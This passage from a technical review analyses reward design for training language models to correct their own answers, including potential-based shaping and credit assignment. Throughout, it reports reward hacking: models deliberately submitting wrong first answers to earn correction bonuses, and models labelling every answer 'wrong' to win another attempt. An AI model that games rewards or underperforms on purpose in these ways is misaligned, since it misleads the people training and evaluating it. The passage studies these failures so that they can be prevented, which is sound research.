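Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before they worked on language models. If a robot gets a bonus for every step towards a door and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect unlimited reward by walking back and forth. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published potential-based shaping, a rule for adding bonuses that prevents this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) explains the rule and applies it to simulated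 robots.

The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which estimates how good the state is. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

$$d\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $d$ is the discount on later rewards, or 1 if there is none. The robot now earns a bonus for approaching the door and pays it back when it retreats. Over a whole episode without discounting, every potential in the middle cancels, and the total bonus is the last potential minus the first. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies with such a bonus are the same as the best policies without it. In tasks that end after a limited number of steps, this guarantee also requires the final state to have a potential of zero.

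SCoRe's bonus looks like an example of this rule. If the potential is $\alpha$ times the score of the model's latest answer, then going from the first attempt to the second earns $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$. But by the same rule the first attempt should earn a bonus too. It takes the model from having no answer, with a potential of zero, to having one with a potential of $\alpha r_1$. Adding this missing term gives

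$$\alpha\,r_1 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1) = \alpha\,r_2$$

The first attempt's score cancels out of the bonus, so the reward for the whole exchange becomes $r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$. With $\alpha = 10$, a model receives a reward of 12 for being right both times and 11 for going from wrong to right. Staging an error now lowers the reward by one point instead of raising it by nine.

Unfortunately, the preference for correcting disappears with it. The remaining reward is the ordinary one for correct answers, with extra weight on the second attempt, and a model can earn all of it by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer. If the designer also sets the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, the bonuses cancel completely and leave $r_1 + r_2$.

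The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus won't change which policies are best, but an improvement bonus is meant to change that. Potential-based shaping can still affect how fast a model learns, and Müller and Kudenko use it for this purpose. They obtain their potentials from a small vision-language model that often misjudges which of two images is closer to the goal. In their framework, such mistakes slow learning but don't change which behaviour is best.

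### The dilemma

The 100 problems from earlier show what happens when a designer tries to reward correction. The table adds a third policy, which could answer 90 of the problems correctly on the first attempt but instead answers all 90 incorrectly first and correctly second.

| Reward for the whole exchange | Correcting | Repeating | Staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempts, no bonus | 150 | 180 | 90 |
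| Wan and colleagues' reward | 75 | 67.5 | 90 |
| CoCoS, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 60 | 45 | 90 |
| SCoRe, $\alpha = 10$ | 450 | 180 | 990 |
| SCoRe with the missing term | 1,050 | 1,080 | 990 |

A real repair and a staged error both count as wrong–right in the answer check, so no choice of rewards for the four outcomes can encourage one without the other. If wrong–right gets a higher reward than right–right, a model that could have answered correctly at once earns more by staging an error. If it doesn't, answering correctly at once and repeating the answer earns at least as much as any correction.

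A designer could penalize right-to-wrong changes without giving extra reward for wrong-to-right ones. For example, the reward could be 1 for any right second attempt and -0.5 for a right-to-wrong change. A model that never loses its right answers would gain nothing by staging errors. But this reward also gives the model a reason to stop revising, because the surest way to avoid the penalty is to repeat the first answer every time.

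Kumar and colleagues tried a setting close to the dividing line. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and also counted 80% of the second attempt's reward, including the bonus, towards the first attempt. The first attempt's total was then $0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2$, which is 1.8 when both attempts are right and 1.6 when only the second is. The model stopped correcting itself, as it had without a bonus. The dilemma predicts this result, although this setting also divides credit between the attempts differently from SCoRe's usual one.

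Rewarding wrong–right more than right–right is the worse side of the dilemma, because it discourages correct first attempts on every problem the model can already solve. If right–right gets at least as much reward as wrong–right, a model that can't solve a problem on its first attempt is still rewarded for fixing its mistake, since a repaired answer gets more reward than two wrong ones. The weakness of this second design is that repairs may be too rare for the reward to reinforce, while copying the first answer is easy to learn.

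The dilemma also assumes that the total reward shapes both attempts. Designers can avoid the dilemma by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, by using a KL penalty to keep first attempts close to the original model's, or by leaving first attempts out of the update (masking).

### Staged errors in training

Three groups have reported models making their first attempts worse to earn a bonus.

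Cho and colleagues saw both sides of the dilemma when they varied $\gamma$, and they settled on 0.5. At 0, only the difference between the scores counted, and training often increased it by lowering the first score. At 1, only the second attempt counted, and the two attempts became closely tied and the model did not learn to correct itself. At 2, the reward was the sum of the scores, and training was unstable, which they attribute to the difficulty of telling which attempt had produced the reward.

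It makes sense that the incentive was most harmful when $\gamma$ was 0. Both attempts come from the same parameters, so a model that gets better at programming usually improves both. Raising both scores by the same amount earns no reward when $\gamma$ is 0 but earns half of the increase when $\gamma$ is 0.5, so training then rewards getting better at the task itself.

Ding and colleagues give the clearest example of a staged error. They repeated the Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct run from the previous section but used Wan and colleagues' reward, and after about 200 steps the model began to exploit it. In their example, a multiple-choice question gives the ratio of lengths AB to AC as 2:5 and the length of AC as 25, and asks for AB. The model worked out that AB is 10, checked the ratio, and wrote that the correct answer was option B, but then submitted D as its first answer. On its second attempt it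 repeated the calculation, submitted B and earned the full reward of 1. Submitting B both times would have earned 0.75.

In this run, the model's second attempts got worse, though a model that stages errors can in principle keep them as good as ever. Ding and colleagues report that training became unstable and that the model's reasoning got worse overall. One possible reason is that the reward had taught the model to submit answers that contradicted its own reasoning, and that this habit spread to the second attempt. When they later used the same reward with first answers masked, the gap between attempts widened steadily without this problem.

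The third report comes from *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, by Soheil Abbasloo and Peng Cheng. They train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, and judge that argument before answering again. They point out that a reward for correcting a flawed first answer gives the model a reason to make that answer worse, so that there is always something to correct, and they write that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase". They give no figures or examples and don't say which version of the reward caused it.

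The final reward would not obviously cause models to stage errors, because a staged error earns at most as much as a right first answer. A right first answer followed by a right final answer earns 2, before a further credit for judging the argument correctly. A wrong first answer followed by a right final answer also earns 2 if the model's argument against the first answer proposed a wrong answer, but only 1 if it proposed the right one.

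They also tested a variant in which staging an error could increase the reward. An exchange that was right throughout received 1.5, while a correction that the model made without help from the argument received 2.3. After 150 steps, this model got 231 of 327 first answers right, one fewer than the model trained with the final reward. So an incentive to stage errors doesn't always produce them, at least in a single run of this length. Staging was also harder to exploit in this set-up, because the model's own argument could reveal the right answer and reduce the reward to 1.

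### Whether the errors are deliberate

Ding and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both describe the models as deliberately lowering their first scores. "Deliberately" could mean that the model gave a wrong answer when it was able to give a correct one, or that it planned the error so that it could correct it later.

The geometry example supports the first meaning. The model had written the right option before it submitted a different one, so the wrong answer wasn't due to a lack of ability, which is enough to call it a staged error. An accidental mix-up of letters could look the same in one response, but Ding and colleagues found this behaviour alongside a change in the training curves, in a run whose reward favoured it. They don't report how many of the wrong first answers followed correct reasoning.

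The second meaning has no such support. The model doesn't mention the reward or its coming second attempt in its reasoning, and training can produce staged errors without the model planning them. If writing D after working out B earns more in some responses, the update makes it more probable, and after enough updates it becomes a habit. Cho and colleagues' evidence is more indirect, since a falling first-attempt score doesn't show what the model could have answered.

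Other examples are harder to classify. Cho and colleagues give one in which a model trained with $\gamma = 0.5$ has to write a function that detects duplicates in a list. The first attempt contains the right code but fails because it names the function `contains_duplicate`, while the tests call `test_duplicate`. The second attempt changes the name and passes. They present this as a successful correction, and it may well be one, since small models often get names wrong. But a staged error would also look like a correct solution with one trivial flaw, and the reward for this exchange was twice the reward for using the right name at once.

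### First attempts under the remaining incentive

A model that stages errors should do worse on first attempts than a similar model without the incentive. Of the three rewards, SCoRe's gives the largest incentive when rewards are summed over both attempts, but Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus for the second attempt didn't directly reinforce wrong first attempts. Their results on MATH show little sign of staging. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0%, well above the untrained model's 52.6% and close to the 61.8% they got by training on single attempts.

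Their HumanEval result is less reassuring. First-attempt accuracy was 52.4%, two problems below the original model, while the number of repairs nearly doubled. One would expect training on programming problems to improve first attempts too. They may not have improved because the first stage of training kept them close to the original model's. There is no model trained on single attempts for comparison.

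Abbasloo and Cheng's own runs of SCoRe, also with $\alpha = 10$, gave mixed results for first answers on nine benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, SCoRe averaged 55.3%, compared with 54.1% for a model trained only to answer correctly. With Gemma-2 9B, it averaged 32.9%, compared with 37.0%. The Gemma shortfall could be a sign of staging, but there are simpler explanations. Half of SCoRe's training kept first answers close to the original model's, about 5% of the first answers in training were in an unreadable format, and the average varied widely between training runs.

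CoCoS is a better test because its reward applies to both attempts and, with $\gamma = 0.5$, is still 0.5 higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers. Cho and colleagues compared it with a method they call Turn-RL, which keeps the first response fixed and trains only the second. The table shows their results on MBPP for three small models.

| Model | CoCoS, first attempt | CoCoS, second attempt | Turn-RL, first attempt | Turn-RL, second attempt |
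|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 54.2% | 46.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.2% | 59.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 48.2% | 60.4% | 36.4% | 55.4% |

For Qwen, CoCoS gained far more between attempts than Turn-RL but started 1.4 points lower, which is consistent with a few staged errors. But that gap is only seven problems out of 500, and for the other two models CoCoS had much better first attempts. Turn-RL also doesn't show how well the models could have answered on the first attempt, because it never trains that attempt directly. A model trained only on single attempts would be a better comparison, but Cho and colleagues didn't include one.

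Ding and colleagues saw clear staging with a bonus of 0.25 for improvement, while CoCoS showed little sign of it with 0.5. Ding and colleagues' model could often answer correctly on its first attempt, so it had more to gain from staging. It could also stage an error by changing a single letter, and the training algorithm scaled up small differences in reward. The Qwen model that Cho and colleagues trained with CoCoS solved only 9.0% of the MBPP problems at the start of this training. For most of them it had no correct answer to withhold, and learning to write working programs was the main way to earn more reward.

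## Which attempt receives the credit

The dilemma in the previous section depends on the total reward for an exchange reinforcing both attempts. A designer can keep the same rewards but change which tokens each reward reinforces. This choice, known as credit assignment, largely determines whether an improvement bonus leads a model to stage errors.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, describes the default, in which GRPO and similar methods give every token in an exchange the same credit. In a long task with many tool calls, one wrong call near the start can therefore make dozens of correct later steps less probable. In the two-attempt task, a successful repair also makes the wrong first attempt more probable.

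### The same rewards, credited in two ways

The alternative is per-turn credit, in which each attempt is reinforced only by its own reward. The table compares the two methods for SCoRe's reward with $\alpha = 10$, leaving out the KL penalty.

| Outcome | Whole-exchange credit, both attempts | Per-turn credit, first attempt | Per-turn credit, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong–right | 11 | 0 | 11 |
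| Right–right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong–wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right–wrong | −9 | 1 | −10 |

With per-turn credit, the first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the model does next. A model that makes an error on purpose so that it can correct it therefore always loses the first attempt's point.

SCoRe uses per-turn credit, but this is easy to miss because the second stage is written in the paper's main text as maximising the sum of both attempts' rewards. A model that maximised that sum would make errors on purpose. In the appendix, however, Kumar and colleagues explain that they credited each attempt only with its immediate reward, so the training doesn't follow the gradient of the sum. Cho and colleagues also describe SCoRe as scoring each turn independently.

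A drawback of per-turn credit is that the model gets no direct reward for writing first attempts that it can later check. A wrong first attempt that sets out its steps clearly may be much easier to correct than a muddled one, yet both earn 0.

### What is left of the bonus

Per-turn credit also changes what the bonus does. Kumar and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by the credit for that answer. When the model writes its second attempt $y_2$, its context $c$ already contains the first attempt, so $r_1$ is fixed. The average contribution of the term $-\alpha r_1$ to the second attempt's update is

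$$\mathbb{E}_{y_2}\!\left[-\alpha r_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid c)\right] = -\alpha r_1 \sum_{y_2} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid c) = -\alpha r_1 \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible second attempts add up to 1, so they can't all rise or fall together, and adding the same amount to each one's reward changes nothing on average. This leaves a reward of $r_1$ for the first attempt and $(1+\alpha)\,r_2$ for the second. With $\alpha = 10$, the second attempt's correctness counts 11 times as much as before, relative to the first attempt's reward and the KL penalty.

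The table shows the same thing. After a wrong first attempt, a right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one. After a right first attempt, the difference is also 11, between 1 and −10. The bonus therefore gives the model more reason to be right the second time, but it adds as much reason to keep a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

Kumar and colleagues explain the bonus differently. They say it emphasises changes in correctness and so discourages the model from repeating its first answer. If the derivation is right, multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11 should work about as well, but they didn't test this.

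The derivation holds on average, but single updates can look quite different. Suppose a group contains one exchange of each kind. The second attempts earn 11, 1, 0 and −10, with an average of 0.5. The repair is 10.5 above average and the kept right answer only 0.5 above, so the update directly reinforces the repair much more strongly. However, the spoiled answer is 10.5 below average, and making it less probable also makes keeping the right answer more probable. Over many samples the two effects balance, although the extra noise can affect learning in the meantime.

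The two attempts share their parameters, so an update for the second attempt also changes the first, and a bonus that gives the second attempt 11 times the weight makes this side effect larger. The bonus also increases the spread of the rewards, and GRPO divides by that spread, which cancels part of the multiplier. Because the spread depends on the sampled second attempts too, the term with $r_1$ no longer averages out exactly. Many algorithms also use clipping, which limits how far an answer's probability can move when they reuse a batch of samples. This limit can differ for answers above and below the baseline, so subtracting $\alpha r_1$ can change an answer's limit by moving it across the baseline.

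### The bonus in PAG

Jiang and colleagues added SCoRe's bonus to PAG, in which the model writes an answer, gives a verdict on it and revises it only if the verdict is "wrong". Each output gets credit only for its own reward. (The next section covers the failure caused by letting credit flow back to the verdict.) They set $\alpha = 1$, which by the derivation above should double the weight of the revised answer.

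On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, adding the bonus alone changed final accuracy from 64.7% to 64.4%. Jiang and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually normalises (rescales) all the credit in a batch together. They then tried normalising the credit for answers separately from the credit for verdicts. Alone, this left accuracy at 64.7%, but combined with the bonus it raised accuracy to 65.2%.

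They suggest that including the verdicts in the rescaling diluted the bonus. This fits the derivation, because if the bonus only changes the relative weight of the second answer, any rescaling of the weights can undo it. They also trained without a KL penalty, which further limits what the bonus can affect.

Still, both results are within half a point of the result without the bonus, a difference that could be variation between training runs. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 or 10 brought no improvement, which may be more informative. If the bonus rewarded correction itself, a tenfold increase should have had a visible effect.

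### Holding the first attempt in place

In SCoRe's first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a heavy KL penalty discourages the model from changing its first attempt. The penalty coefficient was 0.1 for mathematics, ten times the ordinary one, and 0.25 for programming. If a first attempt has become ten times as probable as before, the penalty is about 0.23 in mathematics and 0.58 in programming, compared with a maximum reward of 1.

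The penalty keeps first attempts roughly as they were, mistakes included, so the model has to increase its reward by revising rather than by giving a better first answer and copying it into the second attempt. The penalty would also stop the model from making its first attempts worse, although the reward in this stage gives it no incentive to do so.

This approach requires a whole stage of training in which first attempts are not supposed to improve. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks wasteful, since a better first attempt should lead to a better second one, and they suggest merging the stages in future work. But when they skipped the first stage, the gain between attempts halved. The first stage also wasn't enough without reinforcement learning after it. When they used STaR instead, the final model scored only 56.2% on first attempts at MATH problems and 58.4% on second attempts.

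This stage assumes that a model can change its second attempt without changing its first. Cho and colleagues found that the assumption failed for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the KL penalty on the first attempt grew uncontrollably and the reward fell to zero, and another small model also collapsed.

Their explanation is that the model's two attempts were nearly the same text. Among its wrong second attempts, 93% had an edit distance ratio of 0.05 or less from the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Rewarding a better second attempt then also makes almost the same text more probable as a first attempt, which the penalty discourages.

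To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen on pairs that combined its own first attempt with a second attempt by Gemini, so that it learned to give two different answers. This version did not collapse under a penalty of 0.25. The original model also did not collapse when they removed the penalty. The experiment supports their explanation, but the fine-tuned model had also learned from Gemini's solutions to the training problems. It could therefore probably earn rewards more often, which may also have helped prevent the collapse.

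Model size alone is unlikely to be the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained their version of SCoRe on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and reported no such failure, though they don't give the strength of the penalty on the first attempt. In their runs, the method only partly stopped the decline in changed answers.

### Leaving the first answer out of the update

Ding and colleagues kept the reward that had taught their model to submit a wrong option after working out the right one, but changed which tokens it reinforced. In the first stage of Octopus, they mask the first answer, so it serves only as context for the second. By the argument above, a right second answer then gets a reward 1 higher than a wrong one, whether the first answer was wrong (1 against 0) or right (0.75 against −0.25). Normalisation and the deliberate choice of wrong–right examples complicate this, but a wrong first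 answer no longer gets any direct credit for the correction that follows.

Even with masking, training on the second answer can change the first, because the same parameters produce both. Ding and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty on the first answer, as in SCoRe. With both the mask and the penalty, the model no longer made errors in its first answer in order to correct them in the second.

The second stage drops this penalty and trains first answers again, but only when both answers are right or both are wrong. If the model corrects a wrong first answer, the update reinforces the correction and does not train the first answer.

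*C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to agents that call tools. It finds undesirable behaviour inside successful attempts and reduces the credit for those passages, without changing the reward. This improved results on several benchmarks, whereas adding the same signal to the reward did not consistently improve them.

Selective masking may leave a smaller incentive to get the first answer wrong. If the second answer is right in every exchange in a group but some first answers are wrong, the wrong–right exchanges receive a reward of 1 and the right–right ones receive 0.75, which is below the group's average. The update would then make right first answers less probable, while the mask leaves the wrong ones out of the update. Octopus avoids this by balancing successes and failures in each group, which lowers the average, but easy problems may have no failures to include.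 Ding and colleagues report no sign of this problem, and a higher reward for right–right exchanges in the second stage would prevent it.

Without the first stage, the method's average on the seven benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 69.8. The best ordinary reinforcement learning baseline reached 70.7. Wan and colleagues' method, which uses the same kind of reward but trains both answers together, reached 68.3. These scores measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the difference came from correction.

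Octopus also needs more preparation than the other methods. The model first learns the two-answer format from 10,000 examples, in which a larger model, given the correct solution, wrote the second answers. Training then depends on the recombined examples described earlier.

### One first attempt for the whole group

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several credit rules on one task. The model receives a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it, then receives the chart its code produced, or an error message, and revises the code. Because the model gets outside feedback, the results may not carry over to models that have to find their own errors. But the score is continuous, and the comparison shows the effects of the credit rules unusually clearly.

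In one version, the model writes a single first attempt for each problem and then eight revisions of it. The algorithm compares the revisions only with each other and trains only on their tokens. All eight follow the same first attempt, so the term $-\alpha r_1$ is the same for each, and subtracting the group average removes it. Dividing by the spread then removes the factor of $1+\alpha$, so SCoRe's bonus would have no effect.

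Comparisons are also fairer when they start from the same point. *From Reasoning to Agentic* shows that if two continuations start from the same restored state and follow the same rules afterwards, the average difference in their rewards is an unbiased estimate of what the choice between them contributed. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, applies the idea within a single solution. The model predicts where it went wrong, returns to that step and samples several new continuations. This method consistently outperformed both standard GRPO and returning to a random step.

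Tang and colleagues compared the shared first attempt with whole-exchange credit and with combinations of methods. In the table, the bonus is 0.1 when the second attempt scores higher than the first. "Repeated" is the share of second attempts that reuse the code from the first.

| Training | First score | Second score | Improved | Made worse | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exchange, second score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
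| Whole exchange, with bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Whole exchange, with bonus and half the first score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt for half the samples, single attempts for the rest | 82.7 | 83.4 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 63.0% |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then whole exchange | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
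| Same, with bonus and half the first score in the second stage | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |

The second row is the fourth and best-measured report of staged errors. A bonus of only 0.1 cut the first score by 15 points, and 64.5% of the first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. The second score hardly changed, so someone who looked only at final scores would have missed the staging.

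Adding half of the first attempt's score to the reward stopped the staging, but the model then repeated its code more than half the time, which is the same dilemma described in the previous section.

Training with a shared first attempt avoided staging and produced real corrections, but it had the lowest second-attempt score in the table. The model also made 8.4% of its charts worse, more than in any run without this stage. Tang and colleagues observed that first attempts improved even though the update doesn't train them directly.

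As the fourth row shows, separating the credit removes the incentive to stage errors but doesn't give the model a reason to revise. Half of the samples trained second attempts from a shared start, and the other half trained single attempts, so no reward for a correction could reinforce a bad first attempt. The model didn't stage errors, but it repeated its code in 63% of cases. Tang and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, revisions lowered the average score of charts that already worked, so repeating the code was the better choice.

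The best second score came from training with a shared first attempt, then switching to whole-exchange credit with a reward for the second score alone. That reward gives the model no incentive to make mistakes on purpose, and by then the model had learned to make useful revisions. Kumar and colleagues' run without a bonus in the second stage is consistent with this. Adding the first score and the bonus to the reward at this point made the model repeat itself 81% of the time.

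The final MM-ReCoder model was also trained using another model's judgement of how similar the charts looked. It scored 83.5 on its first attempt and 84.8 on its second, while a version trained only on single attempts scored 84.3 on its first. Learning to correct therefore lowered the first-attempt score by 0.8 points, but one revision raised the score to 0.5 points above the single-attempt version's. With four attempts, the final model scored 86.5.

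### Reinforcing only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, credit the reflection written between the two attempts rather than either attempt. When the first answer fails the check, the model is told so and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. It then tries again with the reflection in its context. If the second answer is right, the update reinforces the reflection and gives all other tokens zero credit.

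The model had already failed the training problems, so it can't gain by failing on purpose. It also earns nothing by copying the failed answer. Bensal and colleagues hoped that leaving the answers out of the reward would teach the model to reflect in general instead of learning one task.

The models improved on both attempts. On a test of function calling, in which a model must choose a software tool and fill in its inputs, training raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on the first attempt and from 69.4% to 77.3% after the second. The model retries only after a failure, so it fixed about 9% of its errors before training and 18% after.

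Across the four models trained on this task, first attempts rose by an average of 7.8 points, while the gain between attempts rose only from 3.5 to 4.7. So most of the improvement was in answers that the training never rewarded. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B's first attempts went from 6.0% to 34.9%. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning generally. These results show that an update can affect much more than the tokens it reinforces, so an attempt can change even when zero credit removes the direct incentive to change it.

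The paper doesn't compare rewarding only the reflection with rewarding the answers on the same problems, so it isn't clear that the first was better. The method also didn't work for every model. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, didn't learn to correct its function calls. The main drawback is that answers must be checked in use as well as in training. The model reflects only after being told that it failed, so it never has to detect its own errors or risk changing a right answer to a wrong one.

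## Paying for a verdict on an answer

None of the rewards described so far measures whether a model detected its mistake. A designer can measure this by asking the model, before it revises, for a verdict on whether its answer is right or wrong. The answer check has already scored the answer, so a program only has to compare the verdict with that score. But a model can often guess the correct verdict, because there are only two options.

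### The base-rate problem

Suppose 80% of a model's first attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. A model that labels every answer "right" earns an average of 0.8 per verdict without checking any answers. A model that checks its answers can earn less. If it labels 85% of its right answers "right" and 50% of its wrong answers "wrong", it averages 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78.

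With $a$ for first-attempt accuracy, $p$ for the share of right answers the model calls right and $q$ for the share of wrong answers it calls wrong, the average reward is

$$a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

Honest checking earns more than always saying "right" only if $q$ exceeds $(1-p)$ multiplied by $a/(1-a)$. The same multiplier appeared earlier in the condition for revision to raise accuracy. It grows as first attempts become more accurate, which makes it harder for honest checking to earn the higher reward. On problems the model usually gets wrong, always saying "wrong" has the same advantage.

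Balanced scoring removes this advantage by giving a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of answer. A correct verdict earns $1/(2a)$ on a right answer and $1/(2(1-a))$ on a wrong one, or 0.625 and 2.5 in this example. The average reward becomes $(p+q)/2$, so a model that always gives the same verdict now averages 0.5, while the model that checks its work averages 0.675.

Balanced scoring also changes how sure a model should be before it approves an answer. A "right" verdict has the higher expected reward when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right under plain scoring, but more than 80% under balanced scoring. The 80% threshold may be too strict if a "wrong" verdict leads to a revision. A model that repairs 25% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, like the hypothetical model in the first section, gains from revising only answers that are less than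 about 71% likely to be right. The best threshold depends on how well the model revises, which neither kind of scoring takes into account.

Balancing also doesn't prevent another shortcut, in which a model judges the problem instead of the answer, marking answers "right" when the problem looks easy and "wrong" when it looks hard. Comparing verdicts on right and wrong answers to the same problem would reveal this.

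None of the methods below balances its verdict rewards, so their verdict accuracy means little unless compared with the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict.

### Revising only after a "wrong" verdict

In PAG, Jiang and colleagues' method, the model answers a problem and then receives an instruction to check its solution step by step. It must explain any mistake it finds and end with "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". If it judges the answer correct, the exchange ends. Otherwise, it writes a new answer. In training, each right answer and each correct verdict receives a reward of 1.

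This design reduces the incentive to copy the first answer. The model can keep that answer by approving it, so it writes a second attempt only after calling the first one wrong. If that verdict was correct, repeating the answer gets no reward.

The verdict also decides whether the model gets another chance to earn a reward. Because of this, when Jiang and colleagues let reward from the later attempt count towards the verdict, the model began to call every answer wrong, including the right ones.

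The table shows why, using 100 first attempts, 60 of which are right. As before, revision corrects 25% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong.

| How the model judges | Reward for verdicts | Verdicts plus second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always "right" | 60 | 60 |
| Always "wrong" | 40 | 104 |
| Correct on 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | 68 | 84 |
| Always correct | 100 | 110 |

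Always saying "wrong" is the worst of these strategies if only the verdict's own reward counts, but it is far better than moderately good judgement once the second attempt's reward counts too. Calling a right answer wrong loses one point, but the second attempt usually regains it. Perfect judgement would still earn slightly more, but a model can learn to always say "wrong" much sooner than it can learn to judge perfectly.

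Jiang and colleagues solved the problem with per-turn credit, so that the verdict earned a reward only for being correct.

They also tried leaving out some of the rewards. When they rewarded only the last output of the exchange, the model judged every answer correct. It could get the full reward by answering correctly and approving that answer, and before training, its revisions had made its answers slightly worse on balance.

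When the first answer received no reward of its own but got credit for the verdict that followed, the model gave arbitrary first answers and called almost all of them wrong. A bad answer is easy to judge, and the model could still write a good one afterwards. Rewarding verdicts can therefore produce staged errors even without an improvement bonus. Final accuracy rose normally in this run, so it would not have revealed the problem.

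### How accurate the verdicts became

Jiang and colleagues measured verdicts on the models' own answers to 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Right answers called right | Wrong answers called wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 30.3% | 52.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCoRe | 8.2% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PAG | 81.7% | 91.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 47.5% | 57.8% | 14.3% |
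| Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe | 62.5% | 74.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAG | 90.7% | 94.2% | 76.4% |

The smaller SCoRe model probably scored 8.2% because most of its responses lacked the required closing sentence and counted as mistakes. SCoRe trains a model to respond to a follow-up message with a new solution, and the model may have done the same here. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss unreadable verdicts, but the score is hard to explain as bad judgement. If all its verdicts had been readable, the model would have called 86% of its right answers wrong and almost all of its wrong answers right. Reversing every verdict would then have made it about 92% accurate.

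The untrained models' figures follow a similar pattern, so some of the rise from 30.3% to 81.7% probably came from learning to end with the expected sentence. A better baseline is the score for always saying "right", which equals the accuracy of the model's first answers. That is about 62% for the smaller PAG model and 80% for the larger one, and PAG beat these scores by about 20 and 10 points. On the balanced measure, where any constant verdict scores 50%, the two models scored 78.5% and 85.3%.

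The models could also judge solutions they hadn't written. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, a test for models that judge answers, the smaller PAG model scored 78.5 and the larger one 86.6, compared with 76.3 for an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues also trained the smaller model only to give verdicts, with no revision and no reward for its answers. It scored 78.1 when it judged fresh answers throughout training, but 72.0 when it judged a fixed collection. Rewarding verdicts alone was therefore enough to teach the skill, and training on current mistakes again worked better than training on old ones.

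Final accuracy improved much less than the verdicts did. The smaller PAG model gained 3.0 points between its first and final answers, compared with 1.9 for plain two-attempt training. Based on the table, it correctly marked about 25% of all answers as wrong and mistakenly marked another 5.5% as wrong. A net gain of 3.0 points then means that it repaired between 12% and 34% of the errors it caught, depending on how many right answers it spoiled. This model was now limited more by its ability to fix errors than by its ability to find them.

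### A verdict on a challenge

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* asks the model for a verdict on a challenge to its answer instead of on the answer itself. The model writes the challenge, which argues against its first answer and proposes a rival one. It then says whether the rival answer is correct before giving its final answer. The model "holds" if it keeps its first answer under challenge and "yields" if it gives that answer up.

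The model writes the challenge without seeing the reference answer and is told to dispute even steps that appear correct. In training, about 40% of the challenges gave the right answer, so the model can't do well by always keeping its own answer or always yielding. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained only on questions that the original model answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, which left 476 of 2,629 questions.

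The reward for the exchange adds up these terms:

- 1 for a right first answer;
- 0.4 for a correct verdict on the challenge's answer;
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the challenge's answer were both wrong;
- −0.5 for giving up a right first answer and ending with a wrong one;
- −0.5 for refusing a valid challenge, which means that the first answer was wrong, the challenge's answer was right and the final answer is still wrong.

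The final answer earns double the reward when there is no right answer to choose and the model has to find the solution itself. If the first answer or the verdict is unreadable, the whole reward becomes −0.75, so the model can't avoid judging by leaving out the verdict. The challenge earns no reward and is excluded from the update, so the model has no direct incentive to write weak objections.

Unlike PAG, this method assigns credit to the whole exchange at once, so the final answer's reward also reinforces the verdict. That is less dangerous here because the model gives a final answer whatever its verdict, so it doesn't get an extra attempt by calling a challenge wrong.

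#### Why there are two penalties

Suppose the model must choose between the first answer and the challenge's answer, and exactly one of them is right. Excluding the verdict's 0.4, choosing correctly earns 1.5 more than choosing incorrectly, whichever answer is right, so the model should pick the one more likely to be right.

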